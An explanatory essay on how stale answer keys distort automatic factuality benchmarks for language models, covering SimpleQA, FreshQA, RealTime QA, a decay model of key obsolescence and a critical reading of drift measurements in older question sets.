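# Checking language-model answers when the facts keep changing

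## How automatic checking works, and why the date matters

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a question or an instruction. Some of what they produce is false, so developers and people choosing between models need to measure how often this happens. Checking every answer by hand takes too long, so they usually use an automatic test, or benchmark, which consists of a set of questions, a list of correct answers (the answer key) and a program that compares the model's answers with the key. This works well for facts that don't change, but is less reliable for prices, office-holders, laws, medical guidance and anything else that can change after the answer key is written.

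### One check, step by step

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, is a good example because it has so few parts. It contains 4,326 short questions, each with one reference answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The test program sends the question to the model, which returns text, perhaps a full sentence with Sugeno's name in it. A matching rule compares that text with the reference answer and gives a verdict. The program does this for every question and averages the verdicts into a score.

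In symbols, let rᵢ be the reference answer to question qᵢ and mᵢ the model's answer, and let the matching rule M give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score over n questions is then

S = (1/n) · Σ M(mᵢ, rᵢ)

Much of the difficulty is in M. The simplest version is exact matching, which requires the two strings to be identical after the program removes trivial differences such as capital letters. It takes almost no computation, but it rejects answers for almost any other difference in wording or format. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, a study of questions whose answers depend on when and where someone asks them, noted that exact matching treats "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers.

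Many newer tests therefore use a second language model, the grader, to compare the answers. Wei and colleagues' grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, along with instructions and worked examples, and returns one of three letters, for correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The overall percentage of correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions, so Wei and colleagues also report the percentage correct among attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two percentages. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 40 incorrectly and doesn't attempt 20 scores 40% overall, 50% on the questions it attempted, and 44% combined.

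Numerical answers need their own grading rule. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, a number must match the reference answer to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, instead includes an accepted range in the reference answer. For example, the reference count of United Nations volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, but any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is accepted.

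Neither set of instructions has a place for a date, and the grader normally isn't asked to check the answer key. The grading prompt in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) forbids the grader to solve the problem again or argue for an answer that differs from the stored one. This is a reasonable precaution, since a grader that works out its own answers introduces its own errors, but it means that if the key is wrong, the verdicts will be wrong too and nothing in the procedure will catch them.

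The SimpleQA instructions explain how to mark numbers using the question of how many citations "the Transformer Paper" has (the 2017 paper behind the design of most current language models). The reference answer is "120k". Haas and colleagues kept the example and added an accepted range of 118,000 to 122,000. But the count keeps rising. Once it passes 122,000, a grader following the rule will mark an up-to-date figure as incorrect, and a wider range would only delay this.

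### Stored knowledge, searching and the cutoff

A model can answer a question from stored knowledge, meaning what it retained from training, or it can search the web or a document collection first. Stored knowledge thins out at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff of one model, Claude Fable 5, at January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the release date as June 9, 2026, so the model's stored knowledge was about five months old at release.

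A model's cutoff can also differ from one source to another. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular source. In its example, a layperson wants tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), one version of DeepSeek-V3 gave its cutoff as September 2023, while the test's estimate was July 2024.

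Searching lifts the limit in principle, so test designers treat stored knowledge and search as separate abilities. Haas and colleagues run their test without tools because models with tools get nearly everything right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factual tests from Google, has one test for stored knowledge and another for search. When facts change, an answer from stored knowledge is at best true as of the cutoff, while an answer from a search can be true as of today if the search finds a current page.

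### The correct answer as a function of question and date

The answer to "What is the most populous country?" was China for a long time, but it is now India. In a United Nations policy brief, *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) projected that India's population would reach 1,425,775,850 in April 2023, matching and then passing that of mainland China. Our World in Data reports that the UN's next estimates, in 2024, confirmed the change, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) also puts India ahead of China.

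So the question has a correct answer only together with a date. We can write this as a function of two arguments, A(q, t), which gives the correct answer to question q for someone who asks it at time t. For the population question, A(q, 2020) is China and A(q, 2026) is India. Zhang and Choi give essentially this definition, with the place of asking as another possible argument. A question is time-sensitive if A gives different answers for two dates. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tests for this with a filtering prompt, which checks whether the answer would be the same if someone asked in 2015, 2019 or 2024.

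For each question qᵢ, an answer key stores only one value, A(qᵢ, t₀), where t₀ is the day somebody looked the answer up. When a laboratory runs the test at a later time t, the checking program still compares responses with A(qᵢ, t₀) as though it were A(qᵢ, t). Often nobody chose t₀ deliberately. Zhang and Choi observe that annotators supply the answer that is current when they do the work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about collections of claims labelled true or false. They note that without a stated reference time, a label holds as of the date the annotator searched, and the system under test is not given that date.

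If the answer key still lists China, the matching rule marks "India" wrong and "China" right, both mistakenly. It also marks "Indonesia" wrong, which is correct. Because the score is an average, an undeserved point on one question can cancel an undeserved loss on another, so the total may look plausible even though the key is outdated.

The example is a real one. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found China as the stored answer in SelfAware, a question set released in mid-2023, by which time the UN's projected crossing date had already gone by. SelfAware took questions from older collections, which probably explains it, and it means that a test's release date is a poor guide to the date of its answers. (Jiang and colleagues also measured how far several well-known tests have aged, and the proportions are large.)

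When an answer depends on the date, someone has to decide which date to use for marking. *MEMERAG* (2025), a test of the automatic graders that judge answers based on retrieved documents, illustrates the problem with the question "How old is Yann LeCun?" Is the answer correct if the model works out the AI researcher's age as of the time of its training? Marking by the date of asking fits what a user wants, but it penalises a model without search for every change since its cutoff. Marking by each model's cutoff avoids that penalty and helps a developer judge how well training went, but it requires a different answer key for every model. A single fixed reference date makes models comparable, as long as their training data reach that date and the question states it.

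It is easy to tell a model which date to answer for. Zhang and Choi append a phrase such as "as of 2017" to the question. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes the instruction "Answer as of {year}", and the real-time test mentioned above inserts the current time into the prompt. Naming a fixed date also keeps the correct answer from changing as time passes.

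Including a date in a question mostly keeps the answer from changing, but the accepted answer can still change as people learn more about that date. For example, the answer to "Which country had the most people in July 2023?" rests on estimates that demographers revise. India's last completed census dates from 2011, and Hertog and colleagues say that the date when India's population passed China's is approximate and may move as more data arrive.

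### Three situations that all go by "no ground truth"

Researchers often say a question lacks ground truth, meaning that there is no correct answer to mark against. They use the phrase for quite different situations, and the population of India illustrates each of them.

In the most ordinary case, anyone can look up the answer, but it has changed since someone wrote the key, as can happen with a question about the most populous country. The key only needs updating, so the designs that help get the current answer at marking time, either by recomputing the key from a live data source or by checking the model's answer against current documents.

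Other answers do not exist yet. Enumerators began the field count for India's new census in four states in December 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026) reported. Anyone can ask a model today what total they will find, and nobody can mark the reply until the count is finished. Tests built from questions that resolve later deal with this by recording the model's answer now and marking it once the outcome is known. The price is the wait. (The census has a reference date of its own, incidentally. An earlier report by Hindustan Times gives it as 00:00 on January 5, 2027 for Goa, Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and most of Uttarakhand. Statisticians learned long ago that a count of a moving population means little without one.)

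Other answers could be established now, but only at considerable expense or in the face of expert disagreement. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $14,000 for 1,913 claims, to have three professional annotators check statements from model answers against vetted sources. Even then, 559 claims were labeled "not enough information". Experts also disagree about some figures. *China and India Have Fewer People Than the UN Thinks*, a 2023 Project Syndicate commentary, called the UN's announcement about India premature and predicted that the next census would show the UN's projections to be far too high. Having people do new checks on only a small sample of answers reduces the expense. Using agreement between several models' answers in place of an answer key is also cheaper, but neither method can resolve disagreement among experts.

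It matters which of these situations a question is in. If a program recomputes the answer key every night from the UN's database, the key will keep listing India, but this won't settle whether the UN is right. A question can also move from one situation to another. For example, the dispute over India's population is partly a matter of waiting for the census.

### Leaving changing facts out

Several prominent factual tests avoid the difficulty by excluding time-sensitive questions. Wei and colleagues' rule for SimpleQA was that reference answers "should not change over time". A question-writer could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, since a new season might change that, but could ask who her partner is in Season 13. The rules also forbade adding "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would make the questions contrived. A language model screened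 the questions for answers that might change, and a second annotator then had to confirm that each answer would stay the same. Cheng and colleagues have a similar "Stable Facts" requirement in their test of stored knowledge. For their search test, they kept a question only if all three raters thought its answer was unlikely to change within five years.

Such screening is imperfect. One published example from the stored-knowledge test is a question about the boxer Cristian Mijares's record. The reference answer, 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, stays correct only if he never boxes again. Still, the method mostly does what its designers want. The answer key stays valid for years with little work, and models with different cutoffs can be compared fairly, which is why SimpleQA's questions all had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023.

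The resulting score does not measure how well a model handles facts that change. Every question in the test has the same answer at t₀ and at t, so a model loses no points for having no information from after its cutoff. Two models could get the same score even if one reliably names current office-holders and the other names their predecessors.

Cheng and colleagues' search test does little to close the gap, although finding recent information is much of what search is for. They note that a question is guaranteed to need a search only when the answer is missing from a model's training data, which is hard to arrange for many models with different cutoffs. They chose obscure facts and questions with several steps instead. Their test therefore measures whether a model can find information that is hard to locate, and provides little evidence of whether it can recognize that an older page is out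 of date.

The omission extends well beyond tests of factual recall. *Dating the Model* (2026) used a language model to check nearly 29,000 items from eight widely used question sets in general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and translation, and the model classed none of them as depending on the current date. It may have missed a few, but the proportion is clearly tiny. Tests with stable answers are also still in use. For example, *Thomson* (2026) includes SimpleQA Verified in its evaluation of new models.

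Many questions people actually ask have answers that change. Niwa and colleagues drew their questions from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and judged that the answers to 46% of them can change, often because a company alters a policy or a regulator makes a decision. Older question sets, such as Google's Natural Questions, did not exclude such questions. Zhang and Choi found many there, each paired with the answer that was current when the annotator recorded it.

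## How quickly answers change, and the work of keeping a key current

Some answers in a key stay correct for decades and others for only a week. Whoever maintains the key needs a rough idea of how long each answer will stay correct to decide how often to check it.

### Sorting questions by rate of change

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) sorted the 600 questions of their test, FreshQA, into four groups. Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change (the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping). Slow-changing answers typically last several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers), and fast-changing ones a year or less (Brad Pitt's most recent film). The fourth group has questions with a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open. He was not allowed to play, and a model earns credit only if it points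 this out.

Some false premises are temporary, so labeling a question "false premise" doesn't tell a maintainer how long the label will stay correct. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, but they note that it would become a fast-changing question if Musk married again. A maintainer therefore has to review a question's category as well as its answer.

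Researchers and freelancers, who were paid $2 per question, wrote the questions and recorded the year each answer last changed and a link to a supporting page. Vu and colleagues gave every question an expected date for its next review to help with later updates. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, but the fast-changing group still includes answers that last anywhere from about a week to a year.

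*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a finer scale. Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions, some from older collections such as FreshQA and others written by a language model. It sorts them into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, or never.

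A further label shows whether the rate of change is steady or depends on context. The president of the United States changes every few years, while the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues call the steady kind stationary (2,910 cases) and the context-dependent kind non-stationary (1,121). They also class US inflation as context-dependent, because the figure may need more frequent updates when the economy is unstable. That example is debatable, since the official figure comes out monthly regardless of economic conditions.

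### How reliable the labels are

Piryani and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3, to assign each RecencyQA question to a class. They prompted it 13 times per question and took the most common reply as the label. Thirteen replies don't guarantee a strict majority, since they can split six, six and one. The researchers chose 13 because it is one more than the number of classes, which they thought would be enough to guarantee one.

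Three other models voted on whether to label each question steady or context-dependent. If the 13 replies differed at all, the question counted as context-dependent, even when the three models had voted for steady. This probably mislabels some questions, because a model may waver between "a few years" and "many years" out of uncertainty, even if the rate doesn't depend on circumstances.

Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, with three students labelling each one. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class for 76% of questions and was within one class of it for 81%. When the majority disagreed with the dataset, it was therefore usually off by at least two classes, which is a little worrying. The students also saw a short description of each question's circumstances, and Piryani and colleagues had kept only descriptions from which Llama 3.3 reproduced the intended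 class. Agreement would probably be lower without these descriptions.

Models do much worse at predicting the class from the question alone. Piryani and colleagues tried six open models with three prompt styles, and most combinations scored between 20% and 45%. The best, Gemma 3 with a few worked examples, reached 52%, or 79% if predictions one class off are also counted as correct. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The test also partly measures agreement with Llama 3.3, which produced the labels.

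Gemma 3 also had trouble adjusting its answers to circumstances. Given two descriptions that called for different classes for the same question, it was right on 47% of the first and 45% of the second, but got both right for only 15% of questions. If successes on the two were independent, the figure would be about 21%. The model apparently tends to give the same class for a question regardless of the description.

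It is easier to decide only whether an answer can change at all. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvergreenQA for this purpose, with 4,757 questions that linguists labelled as evergreen (stable) or mutable. Most of the questions came from real queries to a chat assistant. Most of those were mutable, so the team generated 1,449 more evergreen ones for balance. On weighted F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, the best general model 0.88, and a small classifier trained for the task 0.91.

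The classifier wrongly treated "How many works has Stephen King written?" as a permanent fact and the area of Liechtenstein as a changeable one. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about a person's life become stable when the person dies, so a classifier sometimes needs current information to recognize a stable question. A classifier like this can reasonably do a first pass over a large question set, but judging by the RecencyQA results, a person still needs to set the review dates.

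### A simple decay model

Rates of change matter because they allow a forecast of how quickly a key will go out of date. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to change in any given week, however long it has already lasted, and let T be the average time until it changes. The probability that it survives unchanged for a time t is exp(−t/T), the same formula as for radioactive decay. Among many such answers, the expected share that is outdated after time t is therefore

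share outdated = 1 − exp(−t/T)

After one year, 22% of the answers are outdated if T is four years, and 98% are if T is three months. A broad category such as "a year or less" is of limited use for planning because it covers very different rates of change. After one month without updates, 99% of answers with a T of one week would be outdated, but only 8% of those with a T of one year.

In a hypothetical key of 1,000 questions, 500 have fixed answers, 300 have answers that last four years on average, and 200 have answers that last three months on average. If nobody updates the key, it goes out of date as follows.

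| Time since last update | Slow answers outdated (of 300) | Fast answers outdated (of 200) | Share of whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 1 month | 6 | 57 | 6.3% |
| 3 months | 18 | 126 | 14.5% |
| 1 year | 66 | 196 | 26.3% |
| 5 years | 214 | 200 | 41.4% |

The key goes out of date faster in its first three months than in years two through five, because nearly all the fast-changing answers are outdated by the end of the first year. After that, the losses come mostly from slow-changing answers.

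Now suppose that someone checks every changeable entry at regular intervals of length w and corrects it where necessary. Just after a check nothing is outdated, and just before the next one the share is 1 − exp(−w/T). The average over the whole interval is

average share outdated = 1 − (T/w) · (1 − exp(−w/T))

which is close to w/(2T) when w is much shorter than T. With weekly checks, on average about 7.5 of the fast answers and 0.7 of the slow ones are outdated at any moment, or 0.8% of the key. With monthly checks the figure is 3.3%.

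The labour is considerable. Weekly checks of 500 entries come to 26,000 checks a year, and the model predicts about 875 changes in that time, so roughly 97% of the checks find nothing new. Checking the slow answers monthly and only the fast ones weekly cuts the total to 14,000, while the average outdated share rises only to 1.1%. This is the case for giving each question its own review date, as FreshQA does. (The calculation assumes that a checker never overlooks a change, which is generous.)

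### Where the model fails

Terms of office don't follow the formula. A four-year presidency ends on a known date, so an entry checked a week before the inauguration has only a week left, however long presidencies last on average. Over a large set of offices with staggered four-year terms, the error is small at first. If every holder is replaced at the end of the term, 25% of the entries are outdated after a year, compared with the formula's 22%. After four years all of them are outdated, but the formula predicts only 63%.

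Such changes also come in clusters. An inauguration changes the answers about the president, the vice-president and the cabinet within days, so a key with a low average error can suddenly contain many wrong answers. The average share may still be about right over several years, but it understates the errors in a test run that week.

Pletenev and colleagues collected outdated reference answers from well-known question sets and grouped them by how predictable the change was. Some changes were routine, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics, which they updated from Beijing to Milan in one key. The Milan Games took place in February 2026, so that update is now outdated too. Other changes were occasional, such as a new attorney general for England and Wales. The least predictable included a change in Africa's largest economy, from Nigeria in the stored answer to South Africa in 2025. A calendar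 is better than any average for tracking routine changes, and the decay model is better suited to the other two groups.

Bursts of news are a problem because they change T. For the Olympic medal table, a value of T averaged over four years would be far too long during the Games and far too short afterwards. The formula still works if t/T is replaced by a rate added up over time, but someone then has to forecast that rate. For an unscheduled event such as a war or a banking crisis, that is close to forecasting the event itself.

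Some answers also return to an earlier value. Vu and colleagues give the example of the latest winner of the Emmy for outstanding drama series. When they wrote, it was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could be right by luck, as could an old answer key. The decay model counts an answer as outdated from its first change onwards, so it overstates the share of entries that are wrong. For an answer that switches back and forth between two values, such as whether a given law is in force, the expected share that is wrong is ½ · (1 − exp(−2t/T)), which never exceeds one half. With a T of three months, about 50% of such entries would be wrong after a year, compared with 98% under the decay model.

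### FreshQA: the same questions with new answers

FreshQA keeps its questions and updates their answers. FreshLLMs, the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, promises an update "weekly or upon request" and asks users to report anything the maintainers have missed. It thanks five people for help with the updates. This is a small group for 600 questions, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, call the upkeep costly and dependent on a single coordinating team. (Their own test avoids the problem by generating new questions from the news automatically.)

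The maintainers largely kept their promise over the period for which a full list of versions is available. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a May 2025 copy of the project page that lists 54 versions dated from February 26, 2024 to May 6, 2025, an average of one every eight days. Only one gap between versions was longer than two weeks.

The exception is a gap of 47 days, from December 18, 2024 to February 3, 2025. Under the decay model, 9% of the entries in the invented key above would be out of date by the end of a gap that long. Donald Trump also succeeded Joe Biden during the gap, on January 20. For the next two weeks, the latest available version dated from Biden's presidency, and any reference answer in it that depended on who was president was wrong.

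The list ends in May 2025 only because the copy does. The copy mentions another update due on May 13, and there are signs of later ones. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, the documentation for a tool that runs the test, includes sample answers from the key. One gives the age of the richest person in the world, Elon Musk, as 54. He turned 54 on June 28, 2025, so the answer presumably dates from after that. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a site that collects test results, lists a version dated November 24, 2025, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't come from the project itself. It seems safe to conclude that people maintained FreshQA well into the second half of 2025, and probably until late November. It is unclear whether the weekly updates continued through 2026.

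Researchers have kept using FreshQA anyway. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect models to search engines, uses its 500 test questions to measure performance on recent knowledge. Vu and colleagues recommend running the test on the latest version, as close as possible to its release date, which works only while new versions keep appearing. Older versions remain useful because anyone who saved a model's answers from, say, October 2024 can mark them against that month's key.

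### RealTime QA: new questions every week

*RealTime QA* instead replaces the questions. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) describe running a script each week that extracts about ten multiple-choice questions from each of the news quizzes at CNN, USA Today and The Week. They post the 30 or so questions at 3 a.m. GMT every Saturday, with web search results for each. Anyone can then submit a model's answers until the next set appears.

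Nobody has to update old answers under this design, since each set belongs to its own week. The news sites supply the questions and answers for free. But the test depends on those sites continuing to publish quizzes that a script can read, and Kasai and colleagues left out the quizzes of the New York Times and ABC Australia because of extraction problems or a paywall. The sources also tilt the topics towards the United States and Britain. About one question in ten doesn't need recent information, such as one that asks when Internet Explorer first appeared, prompted by the news that Microsoft had retired it.

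If people run the sets late, the questions soon become outdated, though the stored answers remain correct for their original date. Many questions contain the words "this week", such as "Which head of state announced his resignation this week?", from July 2022. The reference answer is Boris Johnson, although he was head of government, not head of state. Kasai and colleagues measured how accurately a version of GPT-3 with web search answered questions at different times after they appeared. Its accuracy held steady or improved for about 24 hours, then dropped substantially as the search results became less closely tied to the week in question.

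RealTime QA has stopped. A file list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows a question set for every week from June 17, 2022 to January 19, 2024, except the last week of 2023, and none after that. The person who uploaded the list wrote "ended Jan 2024?" beside the project's name. *NeoQA* (2025) gives almost the same end date, January 12, and its researchers had to gather 660 later questions from archived copies of the news quizzes. The RealTime QA project page still describes the test as weekly and invites submissions, with no indication that the sets have ended.

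The uploader tried to continue the series by having GPT-4o write questions from Wikinews articles. This produced eleven sets between May 2024 and March 2025, but none between early July and mid-January. Even when a model writes the questions, such a series is evidently much harder to keep going than to start.

An abandoned test of this kind does less harm than an abandoned FreshQA would. The 2023 questions still have the right answers for 2023, and they can serve as a historical test if the prompt states the date. The last version of a FreshQA-style key becomes less accurate every month, and users who don't check its date can't tell.

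The drawback is that scores from different weeks are hard to compare, since a model's score may fall just because the new questions are harder. *NeoQA* reports that models did worse on RealTime QA questions from later dates and attributes this mainly to missing knowledge, but acknowledges that differences between the questions could have contributed. FreshQA mostly avoids this problem because its questions stay the same.

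### What a missed change looks like

An outdated entry in an answer key looks like any other, because the question is well formed and the reference answer is plausible and was once correct. Dates and source links help only if somebody uses them to check and update the entry.

A question can go out of date while its stored answer stays current. One FreshQA example in NVIDIA's documentation asks which country President Joe Biden has visited most "during his presidency so far". The listed answer is the United Kingdom, and the question is categorized as slow-changing. That presidency ended in January 2025, so the answer can no longer change and the wording no longer makes sense. Rafael Nadal's number of grand slam titles, 22, is also listed as slow-changing, although Nadal retired in 2024. Neither stored answer is wrong as a result, but both entries would keep appearing on a maintainer's list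 to check.

Software can do part of the checking. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Every entry in the key stores a link to its source, the date of access, the date the rule took effect and the exact sentence that supports the answer. A program fetches each source again and checks that the sentence is still there.

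Even this key contained an outdated entry, on acute rheumatic fever. Epstein corrected it to the current guideline in October 2026, three months and five releases after the first run. A check of this design would miss some outdated entries in any case. It detects changes to a page, but if an authority publishes a new guideline at a new address and leaves the old page online, the old sentence is still there and the entry passes.

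Epstein could only partly correct the results. Each model had answered every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein could re-mark the stored answers to the affected question asked alone, but had to drop the answers given with the rule, presumably because the models had received the old version. A wrong entry in a key is easy to fix if the test's owner has kept the models' answers, unless the outdated fact was part of the question.

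## What an outdated answer key does to a score

With an outdated key, a model loses points for current answers and gains them for old ones, as in the population example. The effect on a test's results depends on how many entries are outdated and whether the models being compared tend to give old or current answers.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 30 of the answers have changed since somebody wrote the key. An older model gives the answer in the key on 80 questions, and a newer model gives the current answer on 80. Assume that their other answers were never correct, and that each model's success rate is the same whether or not the answer has changed. Each model then succeeds on 56 of the 70 questions with unchanged answers and on 24 of the other 30.

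| Model | Correct on the 70 unchanged questions | Matches with the key on the other 30 | Current answers on the other 30 | Score by the key | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 56 | 24 | 0 | 80 | 56 |
| Newer | 56 | 0 | 24 | 56 | 80 |

By the key, the older model is 24 points ahead, but it is really 24 points behind.

Few tests have that many outdated entries. The error in one model's score can't exceed the share of outdated entries, so the gap between two models can shift by at most twice that share. With 3 outdated entries instead of 30, a model leading by more than 6 points would still lead after the key was corrected. The shift is also smaller when two models have similar knowledge cutoffs, because they will tend to gain or lose points on the same questions.

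### Measuring the effect in five older tests

Jiang and colleagues measured the problem in five tests released between 2017 and 2023: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, about 1,900, and an automated search of Wikipedia and the wider web looked up their current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. Eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 answered the same questions, and a grader compared their answers with both the tests' answer keys and the search results.

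As before, let rᵢ be the reference answer to question i and mᵢ the model's answer, and let cᵢ be the current answer. The study has three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with rᵢ ≠ cᵢ

Evaluation Misleading Rate = share with mᵢ = cᵢ and mᵢ ≠ rᵢ

Temporal Alignment Gap = (share with mᵢ = cᵢ) − (share with mᵢ = rᵢ)

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of entries in the answer key that are outdated. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong. The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's true score minus its score by the key, so a positive gap means the key gives the model too low a score.

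The gap and the misleading rate are closely related. Let B be the share of answers that match both the key and the current fact, E the share that match only the current fact, and R the share that match only the key. The true score is B + E and the score by the key is B + R, so

Temporal Alignment Gap = (B + E) − (B + R) = E − R

E is the misleading rate, and R is the share of questions on which the model gets credit for an outdated answer. Jiang and colleagues don't report R, but readers can calculate it from their tables by subtracting the gap from E. For GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, E was 23.1% and the gap was 15.6 points, so R was about 7.5%.

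An outdated key can produce the right score even when it misjudges many answers. Llama-3-8B matched 28.69% of the TriviaQA key and the same share of the current facts, so the gap was zero. Its misleading rate was 11.16%, so R must also have been 11.16%, which means the key gave the wrong verdict on about 22% of the model's answers.

The table gives the main results as Jiang and colleagues printed them. The last column is the second multiplied by the third, a calculation from one of the paper's reviewers.

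| Test (release) | Time-sensitive share of questions | Dataset Drift Score | Misleading rate across eight models | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | 3.2% |

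According to the printed figures, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive entries were outdated by July 2025. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, the model's answers matched the current facts better than they matched the answer key.

An outdated answer key can also reverse the ranking of two models. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% by the key and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1%. Against the current facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.8%. Qwen2.5-14B was released two months later, but it is also larger, so its later release may not explain the reversal.

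### How far to trust the figures

Two of the five drift scores are probably wrong, because they conflict with other numbers in the same paper. BoolQ's questions all have yes-or-no answers. If the key has "yes" and the correct answer is now "no", any model that answers the question matches one or the other, so every outdated entry adds to either E or R. But E + R is between 26% and 30% for each of the eight models, less than half of BoolQ's printed drift score of 63.8%.

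The printed drift score for Natural Questions, 24.2%, seems too low. GPT-4o-mini had a misleading rate of 24.1% on that test and got credit for an outdated answer on another 11.0% of questions. Both outcomes require an outdated entry in the answer key, so at least 35% of the entries must be outdated, barring grader errors. The grader was 97% accurate in a human check, so its errors probably don't explain such a large difference. Both printed drift scores match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the current facts on the same tests to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors. With these corrections, four tests have drift scores between roughly 26% and 37%, and Natural Questions has one of at least 35%.

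The search also returned some wrong "current" answers. Jiang and colleagues had three annotators check 105 of the results, and about 90% were accurate. If the other 10% disagreed with entries that were still correct, they would have inflated the drift scores, and a measured 28% would correspond to a true figure of about 20%.

Other weaknesses would make the drift scores too low. The prompt for judging whether a search had found enough evidence allowed information to be rejected as outdated only if it was more than ten years old, so some of the "current" answers may be old ones that happen to agree with an old key. In a check of 150 questions, the step that selected time-sensitive questions caught all of them, but the reported scores imply that about one in six of the questions it selected was not time-sensitive. I can't be sure which errors dominate, so I would treat the drift scores as rough.

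The drift score also counts entries that were wrong from the start, because it compares the key with today's facts and not with the facts when the key was written. In a reply to reviewers, Jiang and colleagues give the BoolQ question "Do you have to pay to use the ITV hub", about a British streaming service. The key's answer is "yes", and viewers can now watch free with advertisements. But the passage supplied with the question describes a paid version without advertisements, which suggests that a free version already existed, so the key's answer was probably never correct.

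GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four tests and Qwen2.5-14B on the fifth. Both models also helped to produce the current answers, by extracting them from search results or judging whether the evidence was sufficient. They may therefore have influenced the answers they were later marked against, which weakens the evidence for their apparent advantage over the other six models. The study included no reasoning models, and all its models have 14 billion parameters or fewer except GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Its misleading rates are therefore a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would score.

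Drift doesn't rise steadily with a test's age. TruthfulQA is five years newer than TriviaQA but has almost the same drift score. This isn't surprising, since the answers to some questions change much faster than others.

In the most useful criticism among the published reviews, one reviewer pointed out that outdated entries make up less than 3.2% of the whole test in three of the five cases, and asked for a comparison with ordinary sampling error. Jiang and colleagues replied that measuring against the whole test understates the problem, because the bias arises only among time-sensitive questions. Those questions alone are the better measure of how well a model handles changing facts, but the reviewer's point holds for the overall score, which is what most people quote.

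The paper corrects the overall score by adding the Temporal Alignment Gap multiplied by the time-sensitive share. In the BoolQ reversal, this lowers Llama-3.1-8B's overall score by 1.7 points and raises Qwen2.5-14B's by 0.6, so Qwen would overtake Llama on the full test only if Llama's lead were less than about 2.4 points. The largest correction on TruthfulQA is about 3 points, for GPT-4o-mini. With 817 questions, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way. Unlike sampling error, the bias from an outdated key doesn't shrink as a test gets longer.

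Rankings can also stay similar when the source material changes a good deal. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared retrieval models, which find relevant documents, on 2024 and 2025 snapshots of the same collection. The two years' rankings had a correlation of 0.98, 0.85 or 0.69, depending on the measure, where 1 means an identical order. However, retrieval models search for facts instead of recalling them, so a newer one has less of an advantage on changed material than a newer language model would.

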